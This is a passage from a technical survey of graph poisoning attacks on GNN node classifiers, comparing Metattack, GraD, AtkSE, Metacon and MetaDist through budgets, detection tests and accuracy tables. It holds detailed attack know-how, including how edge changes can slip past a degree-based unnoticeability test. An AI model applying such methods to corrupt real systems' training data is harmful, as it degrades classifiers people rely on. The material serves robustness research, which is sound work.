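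Memory for the candidate edges no longer seems to be the obstacle. With blocks of a million pairs and ten training steps, even storing a separate copy of the block for every step would take only 40 MB. The network's intermediate results would need more memory, but they grow with the numbers of nodes and edges, not with the number of pairs. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest using few training steps to make direct poisoning feasible on larger graphs. However, a short run may produce a weak attack, as it did on PolBlogs, and on a graph this large there is no exact result to compare it with.

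## Running the test and reading the accuracy drops

Many of the published figures on poisoned GNNs come from versions of an experiment that Zügner and Günnemann ran in 2019 on graphs small enough for the exact attack. Researchers still use the experiment. The tests of *RGDM*, a defence published in November 2026, use Meta-Self on Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs, and the approximate A-Meta-Self on PubMed.

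### The 2019 set-up

In this gray-box test, the attacker knows the labels of 10% of the nodes (281 papers on Cora-ML, 211 on Citeseer and 122 blogs on PolBlogs) but not the victim's model. The attacker uses the linear surrogate to choose which edges to change. Zügner and Günnemann then train the victim from scratch on the altered graph, with the same labelled nodes, and count its mistakes on the other 90%.

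They repeat this for five choices of labelled nodes and train each victim ten times per choice, so every error rate is an average over 50 runs. They report 95% confidence intervals, computed by bootstrapping (resampling the results). But the 50 runs contain only five attacks. Ten victims trained on the same altered graph are all affected by how well that attack happened to work, so an interval that treats all 50 runs as independent is too narrow. This may be why the two results for A-Meta-Both on Cora-ML differ by more than their intervals allow.

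Ngo and colleagues use a similar design in their 2026 benchmark, with five splits and three runs each, but they also tune the victim's settings on clean validation nodes for every split. They found that how the victim is trained can distort comparisons between attacks. Their tests cover attacks on single nodes, but a global test has the same weakness, because the damage to a badly tuned GCN is a poor guide to the damage to one tuned well enough for practical use.

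The attack must also leave no node without edges and pass the degree test introduced with Nettack. For that test, Zügner and colleagues assume that the share of nodes with degree $x$ falls off as $x^{-\alpha}$. They fit one such curve to the clean degrees, another to the changed degrees and a third to both sets pooled, and compute

$$\Lambda = 2\,\big(\ell_{\text{clean}} + \ell_{\text{changed}} - \ell_{\text{pooled}}\big)$$

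where each $\ell$ is a log-likelihood, which is higher when the curve fits better. If the two distributions are the same, one pooled curve fits about as well as two separate ones and $\Lambda$ is close to zero. The attacker may make only changes that keep it below 0.004.

Meta-Self did about as much damage on Citeseer with this limit as without it, and Zügner and Günnemann conclude that attacks should always respect it. Another explanation is that the limit hardly restricts anything. An attacker can replace all of a paper's neighbours in the graph while keeping its degree the same, and $\Lambda$ would not change. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) supports this explanation. It examines the same likelihood-ratio test and three other measures, based on degrees, clustering and homophily, and finds that all of them stay near zero until an attack has changed the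 graph severely.

### Counting the budget

A 5% budget on Cora-ML is 399 edges, but Gosch and colleagues put it at 798 changes. The difference arises because each edge fills two entries of the adjacency matrix. If $\Delta$ is the number of edges the attacker may change, the limit on the matrix is

$$\|A - A'\|_0 \le 2\Delta$$

where the left side counts the entries that differ. A program that takes 798 as the number of edges gives the attacker twice the intended budget. On Cora-ML, that is the difference between a GCN error of 24.5% and one of 34.5%.

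The number of edges in the clean graph can vary too. Cora has 5,429 edges in Kipf and Welling's experiments, 5,278 in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) and 5,069 in the version that Jin and colleagues attack, so 5% means 271, 263 or 253 changes. Reporting the absolute number of undirected edges avoids both problems.

Gosch and colleagues raise the more serious objection that a global budget does not limit the changes to any single node. The average paper in Cora-ML has 5.7 neighbours, and most papers have fewer than three. Replacing every neighbour of an average paper takes about 11 changes, so 399 changes could completely rewire 35 of them. The attacker could instead give each of the 281 labelled papers a wrong neighbour and have 118 changes left. When Gosch and colleagues ran PRBCD against a trained GCN, most of the nodes it made the GCN misclassify had more changed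 edges than original neighbours.

Such changes may alter the right answer. If all of a paper's citations go to learning theory papers after the changes, "learning theory" may be the best guess about its topic. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* measures this on synthetic graphs with two classes, where the rule that generated the graph determines the most probable class of every node. In one setting, the best possible classifier reaches 68% accuracy from features alone and 92% when it also uses the edges. Connecting a node to one more node of the other class changed the most probable class for 9% of the nodes. Adding as many such edges as the node already had changed it for 55%, and adding two more than that raised this to 99%. When the most probable class changes, a model that predicts the new class is right, but the test counts its prediction as a mistake.

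Gosch and colleagues therefore added a per-node limit to PRBCD and called the result LRBCD. LRBCD considers the proposed edge changes from highest to lowest score and accepts each one unless either endpoint has used up its allowance, usually half its degree. In an evasion test on new Cora-ML nodes, the limit weakened the attack much more at a large budget than at a small one. With a 10% budget, a GCN's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 57.4% under PRBCD and 59.2% under LRBCD. With a 25% budget, it fell to 38.0% and 48.5%, respectively.

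The 2019 experiments set no limit on edge changes per node. This probably matters little for the test papers, because in the weight swap the changed inputs alone did a GCN little harm. It could matter more for the labelled papers, because if the attack rewires one so thoroughly that its label no longer suits its neighbourhood, the model in effect learns from a wrong label.

### Error rates under the exact attack

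These are the GCN's error rates under Meta-Self in the 2019 experiments.

| Edges changed | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 17.0% | 29.2% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 34.5% | 38.6% | 26.1% |

The confidence intervals are at most one percentage point either way. Changing 1% of the edges on Cora-ML (80 edges) therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, while changing 1% on PolBlogs nearly doubled the error.

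Zügner and Günnemann describe the 5% result on Cora-ML as a 48% increase in the misclassification rate, which rose 7.9 points, from 16.6% to 24.5%. Accuracy fell by the same 7.9 points, from 83.4% to 75.5%, which is a relative fall of 9%. All three measures are correct, but the graphs rank differently depending on which is used.

| Graph, 5% of edges changed | Rise in error, in points | Relative rise in error | Relative fall in accuracy | Extra mistakes per changed edge |
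|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 7.9 | 48% | 9% | 0.50 |
| Citeseer | 6.1 | 21% | 9% | 0.62 |
| PolBlogs | 16.1 | 252% | 17% | 0.21 |

The relative rise in error makes a model look more fragile if it was more accurate before the attack. The GCN loses the same share of its accuracy on Cora-ML and Citeseer, but its relative rise in error is more than twice as large on Cora-ML.

The last column divides the number of additional misclassified nodes by the number of changed edges, which reverses the order of the graphs. PolBlogs looks the most vulnerable in the first three columns but the least vulnerable in the last. It has many more edges for its size, so a 5% budget allows 835 changes for 1,222 blogs, compared with 187 changes for 2,110 papers on Citeseer. A percentage budget is therefore a poor way to compare graphs, though it is fair for comparing two models on the same graph.

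Meta-Self had the best average rank of the practical attacks at 5%. At 10%, however, Meta-Train raised the GCN's error further on Cora-ML (37.3%) and PolBlogs (28.7%), so a test of the worst case should include both attacks.

### What the comparison runs rule out

The DICE baseline tests whether a GCN loses accuracy simply because its graph has become noisier. *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016) introduced DICE as a way for a group of people to hide from community-detection software. Members cut some of the links among themselves and add links to people outside the group, without having to know the rest of the network. As an attack on a classifier, DICE treats every class as such a group and chooses which links to cut and add at random.

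With 10% of the edges changed, DICE raised the GCN's error to 19.5% on Cora-ML, 29.7% on Citeseer and 14.4% on PolBlogs. Meta-Self raised it to 34.5%, 38.6% and 26.1%, so most of its effect came from its choice of edges.

However, the strength of this control depends on the set-up. In 2019, DICE with a 5% budget lowered the GCN's accuracy on PolBlogs by about five points. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023), which introduces the GraD attack, reports a 16-point drop for DICE and an 11-point drop for random changes that ignored the classes. Meta-Self lowered accuracy by 20 points there, so random noise accounts for more than half of its apparent effect. On Cora-ML, random changes lowered accuracy by only one point, compared with Meta-Self's eight. A random baseline from another paper therefore can't replace one run alongside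 the attack.

Applying Nettack to the whole graph tests whether the older, node-by-node attack would have been enough. For each change, Zügner and Günnemann picked a random unlabelled node and attacked it with Nettack. With a 5% budget, this raised the GCN's error on Citeseer to 31.9%, an increase a little over half as large as Meta-Self's. At that budget, Nettack did not finish within three days on Cora-ML or PolBlogs.

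Giving the attacker the true test labels shows how much the pseudo-labels limit the attack. If both attackers found the best possible edges, the one with true labels should do at least as well. On Cora-ML with a 5% budget it did worse, raising the error to 21.0%, compared with 24.5% using pseudo-labels. With a 10% budget it did better on all three graphs, though by only 0.3 points on Cora-ML. The result at 5% suggests that the search for edges is far from perfect. Transfer may also contribute, because the attacker maximises the damage to a linear surrogate, while the experiment measures the damage to a GCN.

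A test with features also suggests that Meta-Self's search is imperfect. With a 10% budget on Citeseer, the GCN's error was 37.2% when Meta-Self could change either edges or feature entries, compared with 38.6% when it could change only edges. The difference is small compared with the intervals, but a perfect search would never do worse with more options. Zügner and Günnemann suggest that a feature change does less harm than an edge change and should use less of the attacker's budget.

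### Other victims and less informed attackers

The GCN is easy to damage with edges chosen on a linear GCN. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* calls this weak transfer. Zügner and Günnemann also trained column networks and DeepWalk on the altered graphs. DeepWalk learns a representation of each node without labels, and a logistic regression then predicts the class from that representation. The table gives error rates on the clean graph and after DICE and Meta-Self attacks with a 5% budget.

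| Victim | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 16.6 / 18.0 / 24.5 | 28.5 / 28.9 / 34.6 | 6.4 / 11.2 / 22.5 |
| Column network | 17.3 / 18.0 / 20.3 | 28.3 / 29.1 / 32.2 | 7.6 / 11.2 / 17.9 |
| DeepWalk | 20.3 / 22.8 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 39.1 / 34.6 | 5.3 / 10.2 / 59.0 |

The damage carries over in eight of the nine cases, though the column network lost less accuracy than the GCN on every graph. On PolBlogs, which has two classes, DeepWalk did worse than random guessing. On Citeseer, Meta-Self had no effect on DeepWalk, but DICE raised its error to 39.1% and Nettack to 41.2%, so DeepWalk is clearly vulnerable there to changes in different edges.

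Similarly, in the GraD experiments, a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, kept 83.4% accuracy on PolBlogs under Meta-Self, compared with 83.7% under random changes and 81.8% under DICE. If a new model does well against Metattack, a tester should therefore check whether the model resists bad edges in general or only the ones that hurt a linear GCN.

The attack on a subgraph with 30% of the nodes hardly affected the GCN on Citeseer, but it raised the column network's error on that dataset from 28.3% to 31.4%. The attacker was less restricted than it sounds, because the subgraph contained all the labelled nodes and a random selection of nodes around them. The attacker therefore still had every label and many of the neighbours that training depends on.

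### Comparison with a classifier that ignores edges

On Citeseer, Zügner and Günnemann also trained a logistic regression on the features alone. The GCN and the column network beat it on the clean graph, but it beat both of them after Meta-Self changed 5% of the edges.

The accuracy of a model trained only on node features is a natural reference line because edge changes can't affect it. Anyone can train such a model, so a GNN that scores below the line is worse than using no graph. A defender who has never had the clean graph can also use this comparison. They can train both kinds of model, test them on labelled nodes kept out of training, and drop the edges if the GNN does worse. This works only if there are enough held-out labels to tell the two accuracies apart.

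How much accuracy a GNN must lose before it does worse than logistic regression depends on how much the edges contributed. On Citeseer, the column network had 67.8% accuracy after the attack and the GCN had 71.5% before it, so the logistic regression's accuracy must lie between those two figures. The edges were therefore adding less than four points to the GCN's accuracy, and an attack that lowered accuracy by six points was enough. Where edges contribute more, a GNN can lose far more accuracy and still beat logistic regression. This comparison is impossible on PolBlogs, which has no features.

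### Which edges the attack changes

On Cora-ML, Meta-Self's changes were of the following kinds.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Edges added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edges deleted | 15.3% | 3.9% |

About 80% of the changes are additions, and most of these connect papers on different topics, as one would expect from homophily.

But the topics alone do not distinguish these edges much from random ones. With seven topics, two papers drawn at random have different topics at most 86% of the time, and 88% of the edges Meta-Self added joined papers on different topics. Of the edges it deleted, 80% joined papers on the same topic, as do about 81% of all edges in the closely related Cora graph. Meta-Self does delete edges more often than chance would predict. Cora-ML has almost 500 times as many missing edges as existing ones, so an attacker who picked pairs of nodes at random would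 hardly ever delete an edge.

The comparison with DICE also shows, more directly, that the damage depends greatly on which papers the attack connects, not just on whether their topics differ. If half of its changes are additions, DICE with a 10% budget adds about 400 edges between topics and deletes about 400 within them. Meta-Self with a 5% budget adds only about 285 edges between topics, yet the GCN's error was 24.5% under Meta-Self and 19.5% under DICE.

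To look for other patterns, Zügner and Günnemann compared the added edges with ordinary ones by the degrees of their end nodes and by betweenness, the number of shortest paths that run through an edge. They also checked how far apart the two nodes had been before the attack joined them. Meta-Self was slightly more likely to connect distant nodes with few neighbours. But they found no measure that clearly separated its edges from the rest, and they did not establish why the edges are so destructive.

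*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports a clearer difference. With 10% of the edges changed, Metattack's edges had markedly higher betweenness and other centrality scores on average, and the study recommends using such measures to detect attacks. Both findings can be right, because the 2019 comparison was between whole distributions, and a few extreme edges can raise an average without separating the distributions. Any edge between distant parts of a graph also creates a shortcut, whether or not an attacker added it, so high betweenness may be more a sign of long-range edges than of attacks.

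Metattack mostly adds edges, but the share of additions falls as the budget grows. When Jin and colleagues reran the attack in 2020, additions made up 89% of the changes on Cora with a 5% budget and 77% with a 25% budget. The share fell from 99% to 81% on Citeseer and from 88% to 60% on PolBlogs. The strongest attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues designed against specific defences also mostly add edges, although deletions matter more when the target is a single node.

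### The same attack in other hands

The 2019 error rates do not carry over exactly to other experiments. These are the points of accuracy that a GCN lost to Metattack with a 5% budget in four studies.

| Study | Cora-ML | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zügner and Günnemann (2019) | 7.9 | – | 6.1 | 16.1 |
| Jin and colleagues (2020) | – | 6.4 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) | – | 8.1 | 4.9 | 18.6 |
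| GraD experiments (2023) | 7.8 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 19.6 |

The two results for Cora-ML agree closely, but the accuracy loss on Citeseer ranges from 1.9 to 9.5 points. This may be partly because the main GraD experiments use all of Citeseer, not only its largest connected component. The choice of labelled nodes and the training of the victim can also add to the spread. A defence that loses three points on Citeseer would look excellent compared with the last row but poor compared with the second, so its developers need to attack an undefended GCN themselves, using the same graph and labelled nodes.

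Published tables can also contain mistakes. In Jin and colleagues' results, a defence called RGCN has accuracies of 72.01%, 67.12%, 57.70%, 47.97% and 38.70% on PolBlogs as the budget grows from 5% to 25%. The figures for GAT on Citeseer are identical, so one of the two rows was almost certainly copied by mistake.

Later attacks do more damage than the original ones with the same number of edges. GraD keeps the meta-gradient but changes the attacker's loss. With a 5% budget, it reduced a GCN's accuracy on Citeseer to 55.8%, compared with 60.4% for Meta-Self in the same experiment. The corresponding accuracies were 69.5% and 75.8% on PolBlogs, 71.4% and 75.8% on Cora, and 75.0% and 76.2% on Cora-ML. The 2019 attack is therefore an easier test of a model's robustness than the attacks now available.

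## Where the meta-gradient misleads and how it has been repaired

GraD does more damage than the original Metattack because it corrects one fault in how the meta-gradient ranks edges. Researchers have described four such faults since 2019. Metattack puts nearly all its changes next to labelled nodes, and it uses edge changes to attack nodes that the model already misclassifies. Its gradient varies between training runs, and it measures damage against pseudo-labels derived from the unattacked graph. Each fault has a published repair, but the size of the reported gain often differs between studies.

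### Changes that crowd around the labelled nodes

Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, ran Metattack on Cora with 10% of the papers labelled and counted the edge changes by how many of the two papers were labelled. With a budget of 20% of the edges, the attack made more changes between labelled papers than there were citations between them in the original graph. At 25%, the same was true of pairs with one labelled paper.

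The pattern is just as clear at a normal budget. In *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) counted the changes that several attacks made on Citeseer with a 5% budget, or about 183 edges, and averaged the counts over several runs.

| Attack | Both ends labelled | One end labelled | Neither end labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
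| EpoAtk | 31.5 | 151.0 | 0.0 |
| AtkSE | 20.0 | 162.5 | 0.0 |
| GraD | 6.0 | 175.0 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 4.0 | 54.0 | 121.5 |

Only a tenth of the nodes have labels, so if 183 node pairs were picked at random, neither node would be labelled in about 148 of them. Metattack picked only one such pair every two runs. AtkSE, GraD and EpoAtk (which sometimes passes over the top-ranked edge for another candidate) all build on Metattack and also rarely pick these pairs. PGD, which computes its gradient with fixed weights, does not show this pattern.

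The cause is the surrogate's training loss, which is a sum over labelled nodes. An edge can alter the learned weights only by altering that loss, and a two-layer surrogate's prediction for a labelled node depends only on what lies within two steps of it. In the earlier example with two rings of papers, a new edge moved the averaged feature of the paper it touched by 0.45, its neighbours' features by 0.18, and the features of papers two steps away by 0.015. So an edge attached directly to a labelled paper distorts training more than twice as much as one attached to its neighbour. Metattack makes only the top-ranked change in each round, so even a moderate advantage puts edges at labelled nodes first nearly every time.

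Yoon and colleagues checked this explanation in three ways. They computed the two parts of the meta-gradient separately and found that the direct term was about the same size for all kinds of node pairs, while the training term was much larger for pairs with a labelled node. When they labelled more of the graph, the attack chose more pairs of unlabelled nodes. When they froze the surrogate's weights, which removes the training term, the edge changes were less concentrated around labelled nodes, but the attack became much weaker.

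The last result leaves it unclear whether crowding is a fault. In the weight-swap experiment, nearly all of Metattack's damage came through the weights, which are shaped by the edges around labelled nodes. Zhan and Pei tested whether crowding helps by comparing two versions of the random attack DICE. One could change edges anywhere. The other had to place 10% of its changes between labelled papers and 90% between a labelled and an unlabelled one. The second version did little extra harm at low budgets, but with a 50% budget it produced an error rate 56% higher than the first. Crowding therefore helps the attack, but it cannot by itself explain the damage Metattack does with 5% of the edges.

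Crowding makes the attack depend on knowing which labels the victim will use. Zhan and Pei split Cora into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes, ran Metattack against the training nodes, and then trained a GCN on the validation nodes instead.

| Edges changed | Trained on the expected nodes | Trained on the validation nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.6% | 81.2% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 80.5% |

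For comparison, Yoon and colleagues report 83.6% for a GCN on the clean version of the same graph, with splits of the same size. Switching labels therefore undid most of the damage, even with a fifth of the edges changed. The switch is not a dependable defence, because an attacker who expects it can target both sets of nodes, although the budget then has to cover twice as many. Anyone reporting a robustness test should still state whether the victim trained on the nodes the attacker planned for.

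Zhan and Pei's own attack, BBGA, needs no labels. It clusters the nodes and uses the clusters as pseudo-labels. It then divides the nodes into five parts, trains a surrogate on each, and adds up the five scores for each pair of nodes. BBGA discards pairs whose five scores vary more than the median, so a change has to look harmful whichever nodes supply the labels. The tests drew new training nodes for every victim and barred all attacks from linking papers with almost no words in common. With a 20% budget on Cora, BBGA gave a GCN an error of 23.9%. Metattack's meta-gradient, when it had to guess the training nodes, reached 22.6%, barely better than the 21.3% from adding edges at random.

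Metacon, the attack that Yoon and colleagues propose, keeps the attacker's knowledge of the labels but gives unlabelled nodes a part in the surrogate's training. It makes a second version of the graph by dropping some edges at random, and computes class probabilities $p_u$ on the original and $\hat p_u$ on the copy for every node $u$. It then adds this term to the surrogate's loss for each unlabelled node:

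$$\ell(u) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{k\neq u}\big[e^{\,s(p_u,\hat p_k)-m_u} + e^{\,s(\hat p_u,\hat p_k)-m_u}\big]\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity, and $m_u = s(p_u,\hat p_u)$ is the similarity between the node's own two predictions. The term is contrastive: it is small when a node gets similar predictions in both versions and different nodes get different ones. An edge between two unlabelled nodes now affects the training loss, and therefore the weights.

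Any loss that includes unlabelled nodes would do that, but the choice of loss affects how strong the attack is. Yoon and colleagues also tried a loss that trains the surrogate to predict which edges exist, and the attack on Citeseer became weaker, leaving the GCN's accuracy at 70.2% instead of 65.9%. They argue that the added loss must move the weights in the same direction as classification does, and prove that the contrastive loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy under some simplifying assumptions, including a linear GCN and classes of equal size.

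Metacon-S, the version that compares every node with every other, used 22.4 GB of memory on Cora, while Metattack used 5.5 GB. Metacon-D needs only 6.3 GB because it replaces that comparison with conditions on the table of predictions as a whole. Each node's predictions must agree across the two versions of the graph, every class's probability must vary from node to node, and the probabilities of different classes must not rise and fall together.

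Metacon-D improves only slightly on Metattack. With a 5% budget, it reduced a GCN's accuracy to 75.3% on Cora, 63.9% on Citeseer, 75.2% on PolBlogs and 75.7% on Cora-ML, compared with 76.9%, 65.9%, 76.6% and 76.4% for Metattack. These differences of 0.7 to 2.0 points are close to the spread between runs. Yoon and colleagues also tuned Metacon's settings by grid search but ran the older attacks with their published settings. Ngo and colleagues list this kind of advantage for the new method among the field's recurring problems. On balance, crowding seems to be mostly a by-product of how the attack works, and it seems to weaken the attack little when the attacker knows the training nodes.

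Yoon and colleagues also attacked Reddit, a graph of 231,443 nodes, by cutting it into pieces of at most 3,000 nodes and attacking each separately. They changed about 5,800 edges, or 0.05% of the total. The GCN's accuracy fell from 95.17% to 95.04% under Metattack and to 94.94% under Metacon-D. The method can therefore run on a graph this large, but it did little damage in this test.

### Budget spent on nodes the model already gets wrong

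A misclassified node counts as one mistake, however wrong the model is about it. Cross-entropy, which Meta-Self maximises, has no upper limit and keeps rising as the probability of the right class approaches zero. An attacker who follows its gradient can therefore keep using edge changes on a node long after the model has misclassified it.

The size of the effect can be calculated with the chain rule. Let $z_c$ be the model's score for class $c$ at some node, $q_c$ its softmax probability, and $q$ the probability of the correct class (in practice, the pseudo-label). The node's contribution to the meta-gradient is the derivative of its loss with respect to the scores, multiplied by the effect of the edge on the scores. Only the first factor depends on the attacker's choice of loss, so its size acts as the node's weight in the ranking of edges.

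For cross-entropy, $-\ln q$, the derivative is $q-1$ for the correct class and $q_c$ for each other class. The other probabilities add up to $1-q$, so the absolute values sum to

$$(1-q) + (1-q) = 2(1-q)$$

GraD replaces the logarithm with the probability itself and maximises $-q$. Since $\partial q/\partial z_c$ is $q(1-q)$ for the correct class and $-q\,q_c$ for each other class, the sum becomes

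$$q(1-q) + q(1-q) = 2q(1-q)$$

| Probability of the correct class | State of the node | Weight under cross-entropy | Weight under GraD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Already misclassified | 1.90 | 0.095 |
| 0.50 | Undecided | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | Safely correct | 0.10 | 0.095 |

Cross-entropy gives a confidently misclassified node almost twice the weight of an undecided one, whereas GraD gives the undecided node about five times the weight of a node that is confidently classified, whether correctly or not.

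*Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* illustrates the fault with two linked nodes in a two-class problem. When the attacker deletes the edge between them, the first node's probability of the correct class falls from 0.7 to 0.2, and the second node's falls to 0.6. The second node is now the better target because the model still classifies it correctly, but only narrowly. By the formulas above, cross-entropy gives the first node a weight of 1.6 and the second 0.8. GraD gives them weights of 0.32 and 0.48, correctly favoring the second node.

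Real attacks show the same pattern. After Meta-Self, a GCN gives many nodes a very low probability for their original class and many others a very high one, with few in between. After GraD, fewer nodes are at either extreme, as one would expect if the attacker stopped targeting nodes that were already misclassified and moved on to others.

The repair needs no new settings or extra computation, and it uses fewer edge changes. In the experiments that introduced it, GraD with a 3% budget lowered a GCN's accuracy to 75.2% on Cora and 74.4% on PolBlogs, while Meta-Self with a 5% budget lowered it to 75.8% on both. Mujkanovic and colleagues' Meta-PGD addresses the same waste with a loss based on the margin between classes.

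Later studies differ on how much GraD improves on Meta-Self. The table shows how many more points of accuracy a GCN lost under GraD than under Meta-Self with a 5% budget.

| Study | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraD experiments (2023) | 4.4 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| Yoon and colleagues (2024) | 0.1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Peng and Xu (2026) | 5.7 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

Two of the three studies find a large gain on Cora and Citeseer, and the third finds none. All three find a small gain on Cora-ML. The calculation explains why cross-entropy wastes edge changes, but it cannot be used to predict how many an attack will waste on a given graph.

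### Gradients that change with each retraining

Metattack ranks edges with a single noisy training run. The obvious remedy is to train several surrogates in each round and average their gradients, but ten surrogates take ten times as long. Liu and colleagues get a similar effect for free in AtkSE (short for "attacking by shrinking errors"). The graph hardly changes from one round to the next, so they carry old gradients forward:

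$$g_t = \nabla_A \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(A_t) + 0.8\, g_{t-1}$$

The latest gradient has weight 1, the one before it 0.8, the one before that 0.64, and so on. If the true gradient stayed the same and the noise in each round were independent, the weighted sum would be as reliable as the average gradient from $(1+0.8)/(1-0.8) = 9$ separate training runs. The true gradient drifts as the graph changes, so the actual benefit is smaller.

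AtkSE makes two more repairs. The first is needed because a derivative at 0 or 1 can misjudge the effect of adding or removing a whole edge. The attack takes the 64 highest-ranked node pairs, sets each edge to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in turn, and averages the gradient over these values. It keeps the trained weights fixed during this step, so it misses any compensation through retraining. It also misses the interactions between changes that Akhondzadeh and colleagues found. The second repair adds random noise to the node features, too little to affect the classifier's accuracy, and averages the gradient over five noisy versions.

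With a 5% budget, AtkSE lowered a GCN's accuracy by 2.1 points more than Meta-Self did on Cora, 2.2 more on Cora-ML, 0.9 more on Citeseer and 4.3 more on PolBlogs. Against GraphSAGE, another common GNN, AtkSE's advantage was 0.1 to 1.6 points on the three citation graphs, and on PolBlogs it was the weaker attack. When Liu and colleagues removed the repairs one at a time, each removal weakened the attack on a GCN by 0.3 to 1.5 points. They consider the carried-over gradients the most important repair across both models, but the differences are too small to be sure.

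AtkSE steadies the gradient, while GraD fixes the loss. They come from the same research group, and their papers report identical results for Meta-Self, so their figures are comparable. GraD did more damage to a GCN on Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs, and AtkSE did more on Cora-ML. GraD also took less work.

AtkSE has performed worse in other researchers' tests. Yoon and colleagues found it weaker than plain Metattack on all four graphs, and on Citeseer it lowered a GCN's accuracy by less than two points, to 72.0%. Peng and Xu found it weaker than Metattack on Cora but stronger on the other three. AtkSE has more settings than Metattack, and Liu and colleagues chose the amount of feature noise separately for each dataset, so the attack may need retuning for every new set-up. SRLIM also tries to make the surrogate more dependable, by training it so that its internal representations preserve the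 structure of the graph.

### Pseudo-labels that go stale

Meta-Self's pseudo-labels describe the clean graph, so they fit the graph less well as more edges change. Peng and Xu also object that a pseudo-label records only the predicted class, not the surrogate's confidence, so a prediction made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%.

MetaDist uses two surrogate models, a teacher and a student. The teacher starts out trained on the clean graph. The student trains from scratch on the changed graph in every round, as Metattack's surrogate does. The teacher labels each node with a probability for every class (soft labels) instead of a single class, and the attacker looks for edge changes that push the student's predictions away from these labels.

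MetaDist measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It depends on which distribution comes first. When one model trains to imitate another, the teacher's distribution $P$ usually comes first. MetaDist puts the student's distribution $Q$ first, which gives the reverse divergence:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

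With the usual order, a node's weight in the ranking is $\sum_c |q_c - p_c|$. If the teacher is nearly certain of the correct class, this is almost the same as cross-entropy's $2(1-q)$, and so is the waste. With the reverse order and two classes, the weight is

$$2q(1-q)\,\left|\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right|$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability for the correct class. This is GraD's weight multiplied by the gap between the student's and the teacher's log-odds. If $p = 0.99$, a node with $q = 0.05$ gets a weight of 0.72, one with $q = 0.5$ gets 2.30, and one with $q = 0.95$ gets 0.16.

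Like GraD, MetaDist concentrates on undecided nodes. But it puts more emphasis on nodes that are already misclassified than on those that are safely correct, while GraD treats the two alike. Some of this extra emphasis may be useful, because the victim will have different weights from the surrogate and may correctly classify a node that the surrogate only just misclassifies. On Cora and PolBlogs, the mistakes that GraD caused mostly had confidences between 0.4 and 0.7, while those that MetaDist caused clustered near 1. Peng and Xu also credit the larger size of MetaDist's gradients, but size alone cannot help, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged.

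The formula gives zero weight wherever student and teacher agree exactly. In the first round both have learned from the clean graph, so the choice of the first few edges must depend on small differences between the two models.

To keep the soft labels current, the teacher has to follow the changing graph without becoming a copy of the student. If it retrained fully in each round, the two would agree and the attacker would have nothing to maximise. If it stayed frozen, it would have to make predictions on a graph quite unlike the one it had learned from. MetaDist instead moves the teacher by a single training step for each changed edge:

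$$\theta_T \leftarrow \theta_T - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_S)$$

Here $\theta_T$ and $\theta_S$ are the weights of the teacher and the student, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient is the student's gradient at the end of its training. The teacher then computes new soft labels on the current graph.

Peng and Xu tested the parts separately. The table gives a GCN's accuracy after an attack with a 5% budget, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

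| Version of MetaDist | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.23% | 57.55% | 68.06% | 73.77% |
| Usual instead of reverse divergence | 74.95% | 67.35% | 74.99% | 78.58% |
| Soft labels from the clean graph only | 68.37% | 61.48% | 72.42% | 76.32% |
| New soft labels from a frozen teacher | 69.84% | 58.98% | 71.24% | 76.10% |

The reverse divergence accounts for 5 to 10 points and the updated teacher for 1 to 4. Without the reverse divergence, soft labels and an updated teacher together do only 0.3 to 2.6 points more damage than Meta-Self. Stale pseudo-labels are therefore a minor fault, and most of MetaDist's strength comes from the reverse divergence, which better addresses the problem GraD had already identified.

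### All the repairs on one benchmark

Peng and Xu ran ten earlier attacks alongside MetaDist, each with its authors' code and recommended settings. The accuracies below are for a GCN trained on each altered graph, again with a 5% attack budget.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.75% | 72.14% | 95.24% | 85.62% |
| Random changes | 81.79% | 71.69% | 91.73% | 84.88% |
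| DICE | 82.36% | 71.58% | 88.99% | 84.50% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 83.71% | 72.38% | 93.16% | 85.67% |
| PGD, Carlini–Wagner loss | 80.49% | 69.97% | 85.70% | 83.41% |
| Meta-Train | 78.54% | 69.41% | 87.69% | 82.40% |
| Meta-Self | 75.22% | 68.34% | 77.59% | 80.60% |
| AtkSE | 77.15% | 65.15% | 75.98% | 75.40% |
| GraD | 69.50% | 60.46% | 74.40% | 79.88% |
| Metacon-S | 76.77% | 67.26% | 74.02% | 78.58% |
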